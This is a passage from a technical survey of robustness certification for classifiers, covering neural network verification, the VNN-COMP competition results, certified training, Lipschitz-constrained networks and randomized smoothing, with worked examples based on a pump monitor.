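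The first half of the proof shows that solutions are quick to check. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing the violating input and running the network on it, but they did not show that such an input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the states of the units, then use a linear program to check whether a violating input produces those states.

The second half translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy all of them. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For this clause it computes

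1 − ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r),

which is 0 if p and r are false and q is true, and 1 in every other case. Adding up the results for all clauses gives the number of clauses exactly when the formula is satisfied. Two more units per variable exclude fractions, because for x between 0 and 1 the sum ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) equals ½ only if x is 0 or 1. Anyone who could always decide quickly whether the network reaches these outputs could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

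Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It becomes easy only if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. But this is a worst-case result, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. Verifiers exploit this by first computing a lower bound on the margin that is quick to compute, and they examine the states of individual units only if that bound is too weak.

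### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Suppose a third maker builds a pump monitor from a small neural network. With x for the standardised temperature and y for the standardised vibration, the alarm's margin over the normal class is

m = ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x − y).

At (1, 1), or 65 °C and 2.5 mm/s, the margin is 2. If each reading may be wrong by up to 0.7, both x and y lie between 0.3 and 1.7.

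Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of each unit, layer by layer. Here x + y lies between 0.6 and 3.4, and so does its ReLU. The difference x − y lies between −1.4 and 1.4, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1.4. The margin is therefore at least 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.8. This bound is valid, but it does not prove that the alarm will sound, because it allows a negative margin.

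The bound is loose because it combines two worst cases that cannot happen together. The first unit is lowest, at 0.6, when the readings x and y are both 0.3. The second unit is highest when x is 1.7 and y is 0.3, but the first unit is then at 2.0.

Linear bounds keep track of how the units depend on the same readings. The best-known method of this kind is CROWN, which several of the researchers behind CLEVER published in 2018. If the input z of a ReLU can be anywhere between a negative l and a positive u, the unit's output never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

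ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For the second unit, l = −1.4 and u = 1.4, so ReLU(x − y) ≤ 0.5(x − y) + 0.7. The first unit is always active and equals x + y. Together these give

m ≥ (x + y) − 0.5(x − y) − 0.7 = 0.5x + 1.5y − 0.7.

The right-hand side is lowest when both readings are 0.3, where it is 0.15 + 0.45 − 0.7 = −0.1. This bound is much better than −0.8, but it is still negative, so it doesn't prove that the whole region stays on one side of the boundary. The remaining error comes from the line, which allows the second unit an output of 0.7 at a point where its true output is 0.

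If the second unit had a positive sign in the margin, the method would have needed a line below the ReLU. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works, and the best α depends on the rest of the network. Newer versions of CROWN adjust these slopes to raise the final bound. In a deep network, the method works backwards from the margin, replacing each layer with its lines until only the inputs are left.

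### Branch and bound

When a bound is too weak, a verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. For the pump monitor, the natural division is by the sign of x − y.

If x ≤ y, the second unit is inactive and the margin is x + y, which is at least 0.6. If x ≥ y, the unit is active and the margin is (x + y) − (x − y) = 2y, which is also at least 0.6. The alarm therefore sounds for every reading in the box.

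A verifier can also divide the range of an input. Dividing the temperature range at x = 1 gives two smaller boxes with linear bounds of 0.13 and 0.37. Both are positive, so this division also completes the proof. Dividing input ranges works well for a few sensors but is impractical for an image with thousands of pixels.

The next table compares the methods for errors of 0.7 and 0.6. For any error ε below 1, the three bounds are 2 − 4ε, 2 − 3ε and 2 − 2ε, and the last column shows the value of ε at which each reaches zero.

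| Method | Bound at 0.7 | Bound at 0.6 | Proves the alarm for errors below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Linear bounds | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Split on the sign of x − y | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The true L-infinity radius is 1, since the margin falls to zero at (1, 0). The interval bound alone certifies a radius of only 0.5. A certified radius can therefore be small because the proof method is weak or because the boundary is close.

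In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting any case whose bound is still negative. It stops when every case has a positive bound or when it finds a counterexample. If it can split on every ReLU and solves each final linear case exactly, it is complete, although it may need up to 2ⁿ cases for n ReLUs. In practice, most ReLUs need no split. When Katz and colleagues verified networks with 300 ReLUs, splitting on about a tenth of them often left no need to split on the rest.

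### Support vector machines and decision trees

Many industrial classifiers are not neural networks. A support vector machine, for example, scores an input by comparing it with selected training examples (support vectors). If the comparison is linear, the boundary is straight and the exact distance formula applies. For curved boundaries, *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) uses intervals together with affine forms, which express each quantity as a central value plus multiples of the input errors.

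Their example has four support vectors and a score made of squared terms. When both inputs may change by up to 1, intervals bound the score between −9.23 and 12.74, which doesn't settle whether the class can change. Affine forms bound it between 0.20 and 3.07, so the class cannot change. As with the pump, affine forms give tighter bounds because they account for the same input errors entering every term. On images of handwritten digits, Ranzato and Zanella proved robustness for a much larger share of inputs than a comparable tool did for neural networks. The models and the tools both differed, so this comparison doesn't show which kind of model is more robust.

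A single decision tree is easy to verify exactly. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, so the verifier only has to check whether the perturbation set overlaps a leaf with another class. *Certifying Machine Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2022) gives a small tree as an example. The tree tests whether the second input is at most 10, then whether the first is at most 5, and assigns (6, 8) to the class −1. Any change of less than 1 in each input leaves this point in its leaf, but lowering the first input by 1 moves it into a leaf of the class +1. A forest is harder to verify because its prediction depends on one leaf from every tree, and the number of leaf combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

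Calzavara and colleagues translate the model and the attacker into a computer program and analyse that program with sound bounds. The attacker follows rules and has a budget. One rule lowers the first input by up to 1 if it lies between 0 and 10, and each use takes 5 from the budget. With a budget of 10, the attacker can apply the rule twice and move (6, 8) to (4, 8), which changes the class. Engineers could use such rules to describe a sensor that reads low only above a certain temperature, a condition that a ball around a reading cannot express.

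### Operating regions instead of balls

Instead of checking only a ball around a recorded reading, engineers can specify a whole operating region and the class that the monitor should report there, provided the inputs are few and have a physical meaning. For the neural pump monitor, they might require an alarm whenever the temperature is between 65 and 80 °C and the vibration is between 2.5 and 4.0 mm/s. Both x and y then range from 1 to 4. Intervals give a lower bound of −1, which is too low to prove the alarm. The linear bound, 0.5x + 1.5y − 1.5, is at least 0.5 throughout the region, so a single calculation proves the alarm for every reading in it, without any test data.

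Unlike a certificate around a single reading, such a proof also covers correctness, as far as the engineers' specification is right.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype replaced its 2-gigabyte lookup table with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The output is one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had tested the original system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot cover every point in a continuous range of inputs.

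Katz and colleagues checked ten properties with their verifier Reluplex, which extends the simplex method for linear programs to ReLUs. Two of the properties require that the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested. Another property limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing and timed out on four more.

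Reluplex proved one property for only one of the 36 networks on which it returned a result, and found violations in the other 35. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, and that the specification was at fault. For another property, a counterexample confirmed that the network differed from the lookup table, as simulations had suggested, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

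Katz and colleagues also checked balls around five arbitrary inputs. For one of these inputs, proving that the advisory stays the same took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1, because larger regions leave more units undecided.

Verification has improved considerably since then. The 2026 verification competition included 186 ACAS Xu checks, each limited to 116 seconds. Three verifiers solved all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 refutations. A deliberately simple entrant that uses linear bounds without splitting found only 54 of the 139 proofs.

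This approach works only if someone can describe the region. That is possible with limits on five flight variables or two pump readings, but nobody can write down limits on pixel values that include every photograph of a cracked bearing and no other images.

### The verification competitions

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual contest since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. Each instance consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers ran all entrants on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. The regular track contained 3,373 instances from the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants had voted for. The networks ranged from image classifiers to ones that estimate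 the remaining life of aircraft parts or predict power flows in a grid.

The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances, or 94 percent. It combines branch and bound with linear bounds whose slopes can be adjusted, and it runs on graphics processors. The table lists the top four entrants and all others that gave incorrect answers.

| Place | Verifier | Solved | Proved | Refuted | Incorrect |
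|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alpha-beta-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 1,558 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 559 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
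| 13 | Agate | 254 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

SuperSimple, the entrant that did not use splitting, refuted almost as many properties as the winner but proved little more than a quarter as many. Attacks are usually enough to find violations, but proofs often need branch and bound.

The incorrect answers include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. A late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples caused many of Agate's 955 incorrect answers. A tool with no recorded incorrect answers may still be unsound, because a false proof is usually penalized only if another entrant finds a valid counterexample. On the benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, so false proofs would probably have gone unnoticed.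 It is therefore unclear from the score whether ACT is far ahead on transformers or some of its proofs are wrong.

A few benchmarks have known answers. One consists of 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas translated into networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof. Four verifiers, including the top two, solved all 100.

Vibecheck came second, although its two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It combines several established methods with a new branch-and-bound solver. Both developers had worked on nnenum, an older verifier that finished eleventh with 58 incorrect answers. If either program also produced a proof that a separate checker could confirm, an assessor would not have to trust the program's code. Ladner and colleagues call such proofs a long-term goal for the contest.

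The same verifier also won the previous year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solved 2,575 instances on 16 benchmarks, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437. SobolBox reported 1,122 proofs that year, but its method is unsound because it infers the range of a network's output from samples and a search. When the organisers also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, 382 of those proofs no longer counted.

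A plant operator cannot use the winner's 94 percent as an estimate of their own chance of obtaining a proof. Almost a third of the instances (1,080) come from a benchmark with two tiny text classifiers, each with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units. The winner solved all of these instances and 91 percent of the rest. It also solved all 18 instances for the largest network, which has 138 million parameters, but some of those allow only a single pixel to change.

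Selection can also make a benchmark harder. For two sets of larger image classifiers, the designers removed properties that simple linear bounds could prove. The winner solved 80 percent of the remaining properties in one set and 89 percent in the other. On 45 traffic-sign instances, it found 36 counterexamples and no proofs.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also make proofs easier by changing the network. In certified training, they use the verifier's bounds while adjusting the weights, so that the finished network has large margins that are easy to bound.

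The effect is visible in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. A common loss for a two-class monitor with margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The neural pump monitor has a margin of 2 at (1, 1), which gives a loss of 0.13, and ordinary training uses this value. If each reading may change by up to 0.7, the lowest true margin is 0.6 and the loss is 0.44. Adversarial training searches for this worst case with an attack and may underestimate the loss. Certified training in its basic form uses the interval bound of −0.8 on the margin, which gives a loss of 1.17. A loss calculated from this bound is never lower than the true worst-case loss.

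Training on the third value favors networks whose interval bounds are tight, but a network simple enough to bound tightly may be too simple to classify well. For example, the pump monitor could ignore temperature and use the margin 2y. Its interval bound at 0.7 would be 0.6, which is exact. But the new monitor would also raise the alarm when vibration is slightly above average and the bearing is unusually cool, where the original monitor reports "normal".

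*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares the main ways of reducing this conflict. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and linear bounds for the output. SABR applies intervals only to a small box around a point that an attack has found. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss. With equal weights, this average is 0.80 for the pump. The losses in SABR and MTL-IBP are not guaranteed upper limits, but this does not weaken the final certificates, because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately.

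Methods based on intervals, the loosest of the bounds, surprisingly give the best results. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos also found that recent progress was smaller than published comparisons suggested, especially for large perturbations. Earlier researchers had usually reported a single setting for each method, often a poorly tuned one. When all methods were tuned with the same care, SABR generally did best where standard accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

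The 2026 competition report includes figures for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. The developers ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a network classifies correctly. A radius of 2/255 allows every pixel to change by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels.

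| Data and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | smaller | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | smaller | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | smaller | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wider | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

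Certification comes with much lower accuracy. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Siedel and colleagues trained without noise classified 91.7 percent of images correctly. The smaller network here classifies 83.54 percent correctly at the small radius and 57.19 percent at the large one. At the large radius, only about one image in three is both correctly classified and certified.

Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, the true robust accuracy is at least the certified share of images and at most the share that withstand an attack. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, and these alone took about 35 days of computing. The results don't show which of the two CIFAR-10 networks is more robust at the radius of 2/255. The smaller network has the higher certified accuracy, but if all the unresolved images were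 robust, it would reach 72.62 percent and the wider one 74.61 percent.

For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, networks designed with a limited Lipschitz constant have long done better than interval-based training, so *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) leaves this radius out of its comparison with earlier work.

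## Certificates from limits on slope and from added noise

A network with a limited Lipschitz constant is easy to certify because nobody has to examine its units separately for each input. As before, the class cannot change within a distance of g/L, the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. CLEVER only estimates L, but here the developer uses the network's weights to prove one value of L that holds for all inputs, so certifying a reading then takes a single division.

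With several classes, developers often limit the change in the whole vector of scores instead. The worst disturbance lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by the same amount, so the margin can change by up to √2 times the length of the change in the vector. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses g/(√2L) as the radius for L2 disturbances.

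### Bounding the slope layer by layer

The usual way to find L is to multiply the limits of the layers. The limit of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so its limit is 1.

The neural pump monitor has the margin m = ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x − y). Its first layer turns (x, y) into (x + y, x − y), which is √2 times as long. The second layer has weights 1 and −1, whose norm is also √2, so the slope of the margin is at most √2 × √2 = 2. The margin at (1, 1) is 2, which gives a certified L2 radius of 2/2 = 1. This equals the distance to the boundary, whose nearest point is (1, 0).

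The product is rarely so accurate. If the maker multiplies the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and its outgoing weight by 0.1, every score stays the same, but the layer norms become 14.1 and 1.005, and the certified radius drops to 0.14. The product is accurate only when the direction the first layer stretches most is also the one the second layer stretches most, which is not true here. Such errors multiply with depth, so an overestimate of 10 percent per layer makes the product 21 times too large after 32 layers.

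Developers avoid this by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. These matrices have norm 1, and so does any product of them. The first layer of the neural pump monitor is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which is why its bound was exact.

After an ordinary training step, an orthogonal matrix is no longer orthogonal. Earlier designs recomputed an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights at every step, which is slow. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation. Calculating a rotation exactly is also slow, but the steps in a large network are so small that a few terms of a series approximate it well enough. After each pass through the training data, the method replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

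Image networks must also combine neighbouring pixels, usually with weighted sums. Hu and colleagues prove that such a sum, applied to one channel of an image that wraps around at the edges, preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero weight of 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image, flip its sign, or both. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and uses the orthogonal matrices for the mixing.

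This design let them train networks with one and two billion parameters, whereas most earlier ones had at most 32 million. They tested the networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At an L2 radius of 36/255, which allows a single colour value to change by 36 of 255 levels, the larger network had a certified accuracy of 41.2 percent and a standard accuracy of 57.0 percent. A second version, trained for a radius of 1, had a certified accuracy of 22.4 percent at that radius and a standard accuracy of 41.0 percent. The best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2 percent at the same radius.

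On CIFAR-10, a network with 512 million parameters, trained with extra artificial images, classified 92.7 percent of images correctly, about as many as the ordinary network that Siedel and colleagues trained. The 512-million-parameter network certified 81.7 percent of images at a radius of 36/255 and 55.8 percent at 108/255.

Network size explains only part of the progress. Doubling the parameters from one to two billion raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by 1.3 percentage points. At the smaller radius, an earlier network with 86 million parameters, trained with extra artificial images, had reached 40.7 percent.

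Near a corner of the decision boundary, even an exact Lipschitz constant can give a certified radius smaller than the true distance to the boundary. For the pump monitor with the loose-mounting rule, the score is the smaller of 3a + 4b − 10 and 4a − 3b + 9, and its Lipschitz constant is 5. At (−1.64, 2.48) both expressions equal −5, so the monitor reports "normal" with a certified radius of 5/5 = 1, but the nearest alarm is at the corner, 1.41 away. If d such conditions met at right angles, the true distance could be √d times the certified radius.

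Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, proves that every boundary has some score function for which g/L is the exact distance to the boundary. ReLU networks cannot represent that function exactly, because the points at a fixed distance from a corner form an arc and the network's score is made of flat pieces. A simple ReLU network fails to certify a square of readings opposite a two-dimensional corner, and about 79 percent of those readings really are too close to the corner. In ten dimensions, only 0.25 percent of the readings in the corresponding cube are too close. Adding units reduces the problem, but Leino recommends smooth activation functions instead.

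### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing limits the slope without constraining the weights. It starts with any classifier, called the base classifier, and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to choose for such a noisy copy. If that class has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's decision cannot change within the L2 radius

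r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.977 becomes 2.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove this by looking for the worst base classifier that is consistent with p. For a disturbance in a given direction, that classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the disturbance. The boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) away, since noise would otherwise cross it too often or too rarely. A disturbance of size s brings the input closer by s, and the probability of the class falls to

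Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ).

This probability is above one half as long as s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier with the same p gives a probability at least this high.

The formula is also a Lipschitz certificate, with Φ⁻¹(p) as the margin and 1/σ as the constant L. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the input.

For the original pump monitor at (2, 3), noise with σ = 0.8 leaves the alarm on with probability 0.977. The certified radius is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is the true distance to the boundary. The smoothed and original monitors make the same decisions when the boundary is straight.

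For most networks nobody can calculate p exactly, so a tester has to sample. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely class. They then draw a larger, separate sample and calculate a lower confidence limit for that class's probability. If the limit is one half or less, the procedure gives no certificate.

Suppose a tester draws 100,000 copies with σ = 0.5, and 99,000 of them raise the alarm. If the tester accepts an error probability of 0.001, the lower limit for p is 0.98899 rather than 0.99. Φ⁻¹(0.98899) is 2.29, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.29 = 1.145.

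Even if all 100,000 copies raised the alarm, the tester could not conclude that p is 1. The lower limit on p would be 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9. With a million copies, the maximum radius would be only about 2.2. A larger σ raises the maximum radius but makes the copies harder to classify.

The formula uses one half as its threshold because it treats all other classes as a single class. If the most likely class has a probability of 0.45 and the next has 0.2, it gives no radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that a version that uses both probabilities can still give one. This version multiplies σ by half the difference between the two values of Φ⁻¹, which gives a radius of 0.18 for σ = 0.5.

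### What the confidence covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the radius of 1.145 is not guaranteed if a plant installs the base classifier without the vote.

The 99.9 percent confidence means that the chance of the tester drawing an unlucky sample, and so certifying too large a radius, is at most one in a thousand. A tester who issues 1,000 certificates should expect up to one to be false. Greater confidence reduces the radius only slightly. In the example, lowering the error probability to one in a million reduces the radius from 1.145 to about 1.135.

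The vote at run time is a bigger problem. Suppose a disturbance of size 1.1 hits the certified reading. The alarm is still the most likely class, but its probability may have fallen to Φ(2.29 − 2.2) = 0.54. With 100 copies and the same error probability, the monitor could hardly ever distinguish this from a tie, so it would almost always abstain. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could force abstentions in this way, and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the class keeps a clear majority. If the engineers require a probability of at least 0.75, the radius drops from 1.145 to 0.81. The engineers could also treat every abstention as an alarm.

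A Lipschitz network does not have this problem, because it always produces the same output for the same input and needs no vote. Its guarantee is certain in exact arithmetic, but rounding in the installed software can affect it.

### Run-time cost and recent results

On a graphics processor, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. Prediction alone, by a vote over 100 noisy copies, took only 0.15 seconds per photograph, but the classifier abstained on 12 percent of them. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1 percent. A plant can certify recorded readings in advance and run only the vote during operation. For a monitor with a few sensors and a small network, even 100,000 copies take little time.

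*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times faster. The method treats the network as linear near the input and calculates how noise passes through it. Real networks are only approximately linear, so an assessor would have to check how the stated confidence accounts for the approximation error.

Drawing fewer copies also saves time, but it shrinks the radius. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes certificates based on 200 copies for a monitor that detects attacks in network traffic. At an error probability of 0.001, a unanimous vote of 200 copies gives a radius of at most 1.83σ. The monitor's success rate under attack was up to 30 percentage points higher than its certified accuracy. The paper attributes this gap to the small sample, but part of it arises because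 the success rate leaves out inputs that the monitor got wrong before the attack. A stronger attack might also have narrowed the gap.

Most of the recent progress on images comes from removing the noise before classification. A diffusion model, which has learned to remove noise, cleans each copy. An ordinary pretrained classifier then labels the cleaned copies, and each label counts as one vote. The guarantee still holds because the two networks together are the base classifier in the formula.

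The diffusion model sometimes estimates the noise incorrectly and produces an image unlike those the classifier was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for the noise that most misleads the classifier and train the classifier on the resulting images. On ImageNet, this gave a certified accuracy of 74 percent at radius 0.5, 64 percent at 1 and 40 percent at 2. They tested only 100 photographs, so the standard error of the 64 percent figure is almost 5 percentage points.

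The table compares results on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1.

| Method | Guarantee | Noisy copies per certificate | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 99.9% confidence | 100,000 | 57% | 37% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 99.9% confidence | 10,000 | 79% | 64% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | certain | none | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Smoothing certifies almost three times as many photographs as the best Lipschitz network. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Hedayatnia and colleagues start with a large pretrained classifier and a 552-million-parameter diffusion model. But being able to use such models is also an advantage of smoothing, which places no conditions on the base classifier.

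Lipschitz networks are the better choice if every decision needs a certificate immediately. Massena and colleagues built one that assigns a class to each pixel of a street scene. It certifies an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than smoothing. The same calculation can give an upper limit on the share of relevant pixels that an attack could cause the network to miss.

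### Weak guarantees for many small errors

An L2 certificate covers only small errors in each input when every input can be wrong at once. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes that the L-infinity radius is the L2 radius divided by √d for d inputs. With 100 sensors, an L2 radius of 1.145 covers errors of only 0.11 in each. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so an L2 radius of 1 allows each to change by less than one brightness level.

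*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable L-infinity radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, so no other distribution in the class can improve on it.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) states that certified L2 radii also shrink as the number of inputs, d, grows. It cites an upper bound of 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, however, the ball's radius grows in proportion to √d, so the bound stays at about 5σ. This bound alone therefore does not show that L2 certificates fail with many inputs.

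Cohen and colleagues add that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging four neighbouring pixels halves the noise, so a classifier can still recognise the object at a higher σ. A classifier that reads a plant's sensors can also tolerate more noise if many of them measure nearly the same quantity, but not if each measures something different.

A third reply is that the certificates use too little information. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) limits its impossibility result to methods that use only the probability p. For the pump monitor with the loose-mounting rule, noise with σ = 0.8 at (2, 3) leaves the alarm on with probability 0.955, which gives a certified radius of 1.36. The smoothed monitor's true radius is about 1.57. The certified radius is smaller because a straight boundary at a distance of 1.36 would give the same p, and the formula has to allow for that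 case.

Measuring at a second noise level rules this out. At σ = 0.4, noise would suppress the alarm about 35 times in 100,000 if the boundary were straight at 1.36, but only about 6 times with the real corner. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) proves that using enough noise distributions can bring the certificate as close as desired to the true limit. The monitor would still vote using only the original noise, so the extra measurements would not reduce its accuracy.

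They also looked for signs of the problem in real networks, using noise drawn uniformly from a ball. If the usual certificate is exact, the probability of the class must fall when the ball grows slightly. For nearly half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, the probability rose, so a better certificate was possible for those images.

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) instead measures how fast p changes as the input moves. For the pump with the loose-mounting rule, Φ⁻¹(p) changes at only 79 percent of the maximum rate of 1/σ, which also rules out a straight boundary.

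Using extra information takes a lot of computation. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* mentions an algorithm that uses much more information but takes 100 times as long. The general proof by Ettedgui and colleagues requires a number of noise distributions that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, though two are enough when the boundary is known to be a cone with its tip at a known point.

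These methods don't help if the classifier really is sensitive to many small errors, as the monitor with 100 equally weighted sensors is, because a valid certified radius can't be larger than the true radius.

### Small classes that disappear

Adding noise can also remove a class that occupies only a small region. Suppose the pump resonates at one combination of temperature and vibration, and the monitor reports this fault within a distance of 0.5 of that point and "normal" everywhere around it. With σ = 0.5, only 39 percent of the noisy copies of a reading at the centre fall inside the region, so the smoothed monitor reports "normal" there and certifies this wrong answer up to a radius of 0.135. With two sensors, the smoothed monitor never reports the fault once σ exceeds 0.42, and with 100 sensors and a fault region of the same radius, this threshold falls to about 0.05.

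Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, prove that such regions shrink and that training with noise does not necessarily prevent it. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) reports that accuracy on images of cats fell from 67 percent at a noise level of 0.12 to 22 percent with more noise, while accuracy on ships was still 68 percent. An average over all classes would partly hide this loss, so engineers should check rare faults separately.

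One remedy is to use less noise where the classes are small. But if the noise level differs between the original and the disturbed reading, the votes come from two different smoothed classifiers and the formula no longer applies. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the noise level may vary as long as it is constant within the certified ball.

Sun and colleagues use two votes to certify a classifier whose noise level depends on the input. They use the first to choose the noise level and certify a radius within which that choice stays the same. They use the second to classify the input with the chosen noise and certify a radius within which the class stays the same. Both results hold within the smaller radius. If each vote has an error probability of 0.0005, the probability of any error is at most 0.001, even if the errors are related. Sun and colleagues also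 wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

On ImageNet, their method certified 48.0 percent of photographs at radius 1 and 17.0 percent at radius 2. A fixed noise level of 0.5 certified 52.4 percent at radius 1 but none at radius 2, because even 10,000 unanimous copies with this noise give a radius of only 1.6. Variable noise therefore covers a wider range of radii but doesn't beat a well-chosen fixed level at each of them. It also took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for standard smoothing.

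The method may still miss small faults because Sun and colleagues run the first vote with noise at least as strong as the highest level it can choose. In the pump example, noise that strong could cause the small region to be outvoted before the second vote begins.

### Certificates for the alarm alone

The methods described so far protect every class equally. For many monitors, a missed alarm is far worse than a false one, so engineers may accept a simpler certificate that gives no guarantee for the "normal" class.

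*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) derives a certificate from a convex score. A convex function never falls below any of its tangent planes. If the alarm score at a reading is g and its slope there has norm k, the score after a disturbance of size s is therefore at least g − ks. The score stays positive, and the alarm stays on, for any disturbance smaller than g/k. For most curved boundaries, g/k is only a rough estimate of the distance to the boundary, but for a convex score it is a guaranteed lower bound. Calculating it requires only the slope at the reading, not the maximum slope in a surrounding ball.

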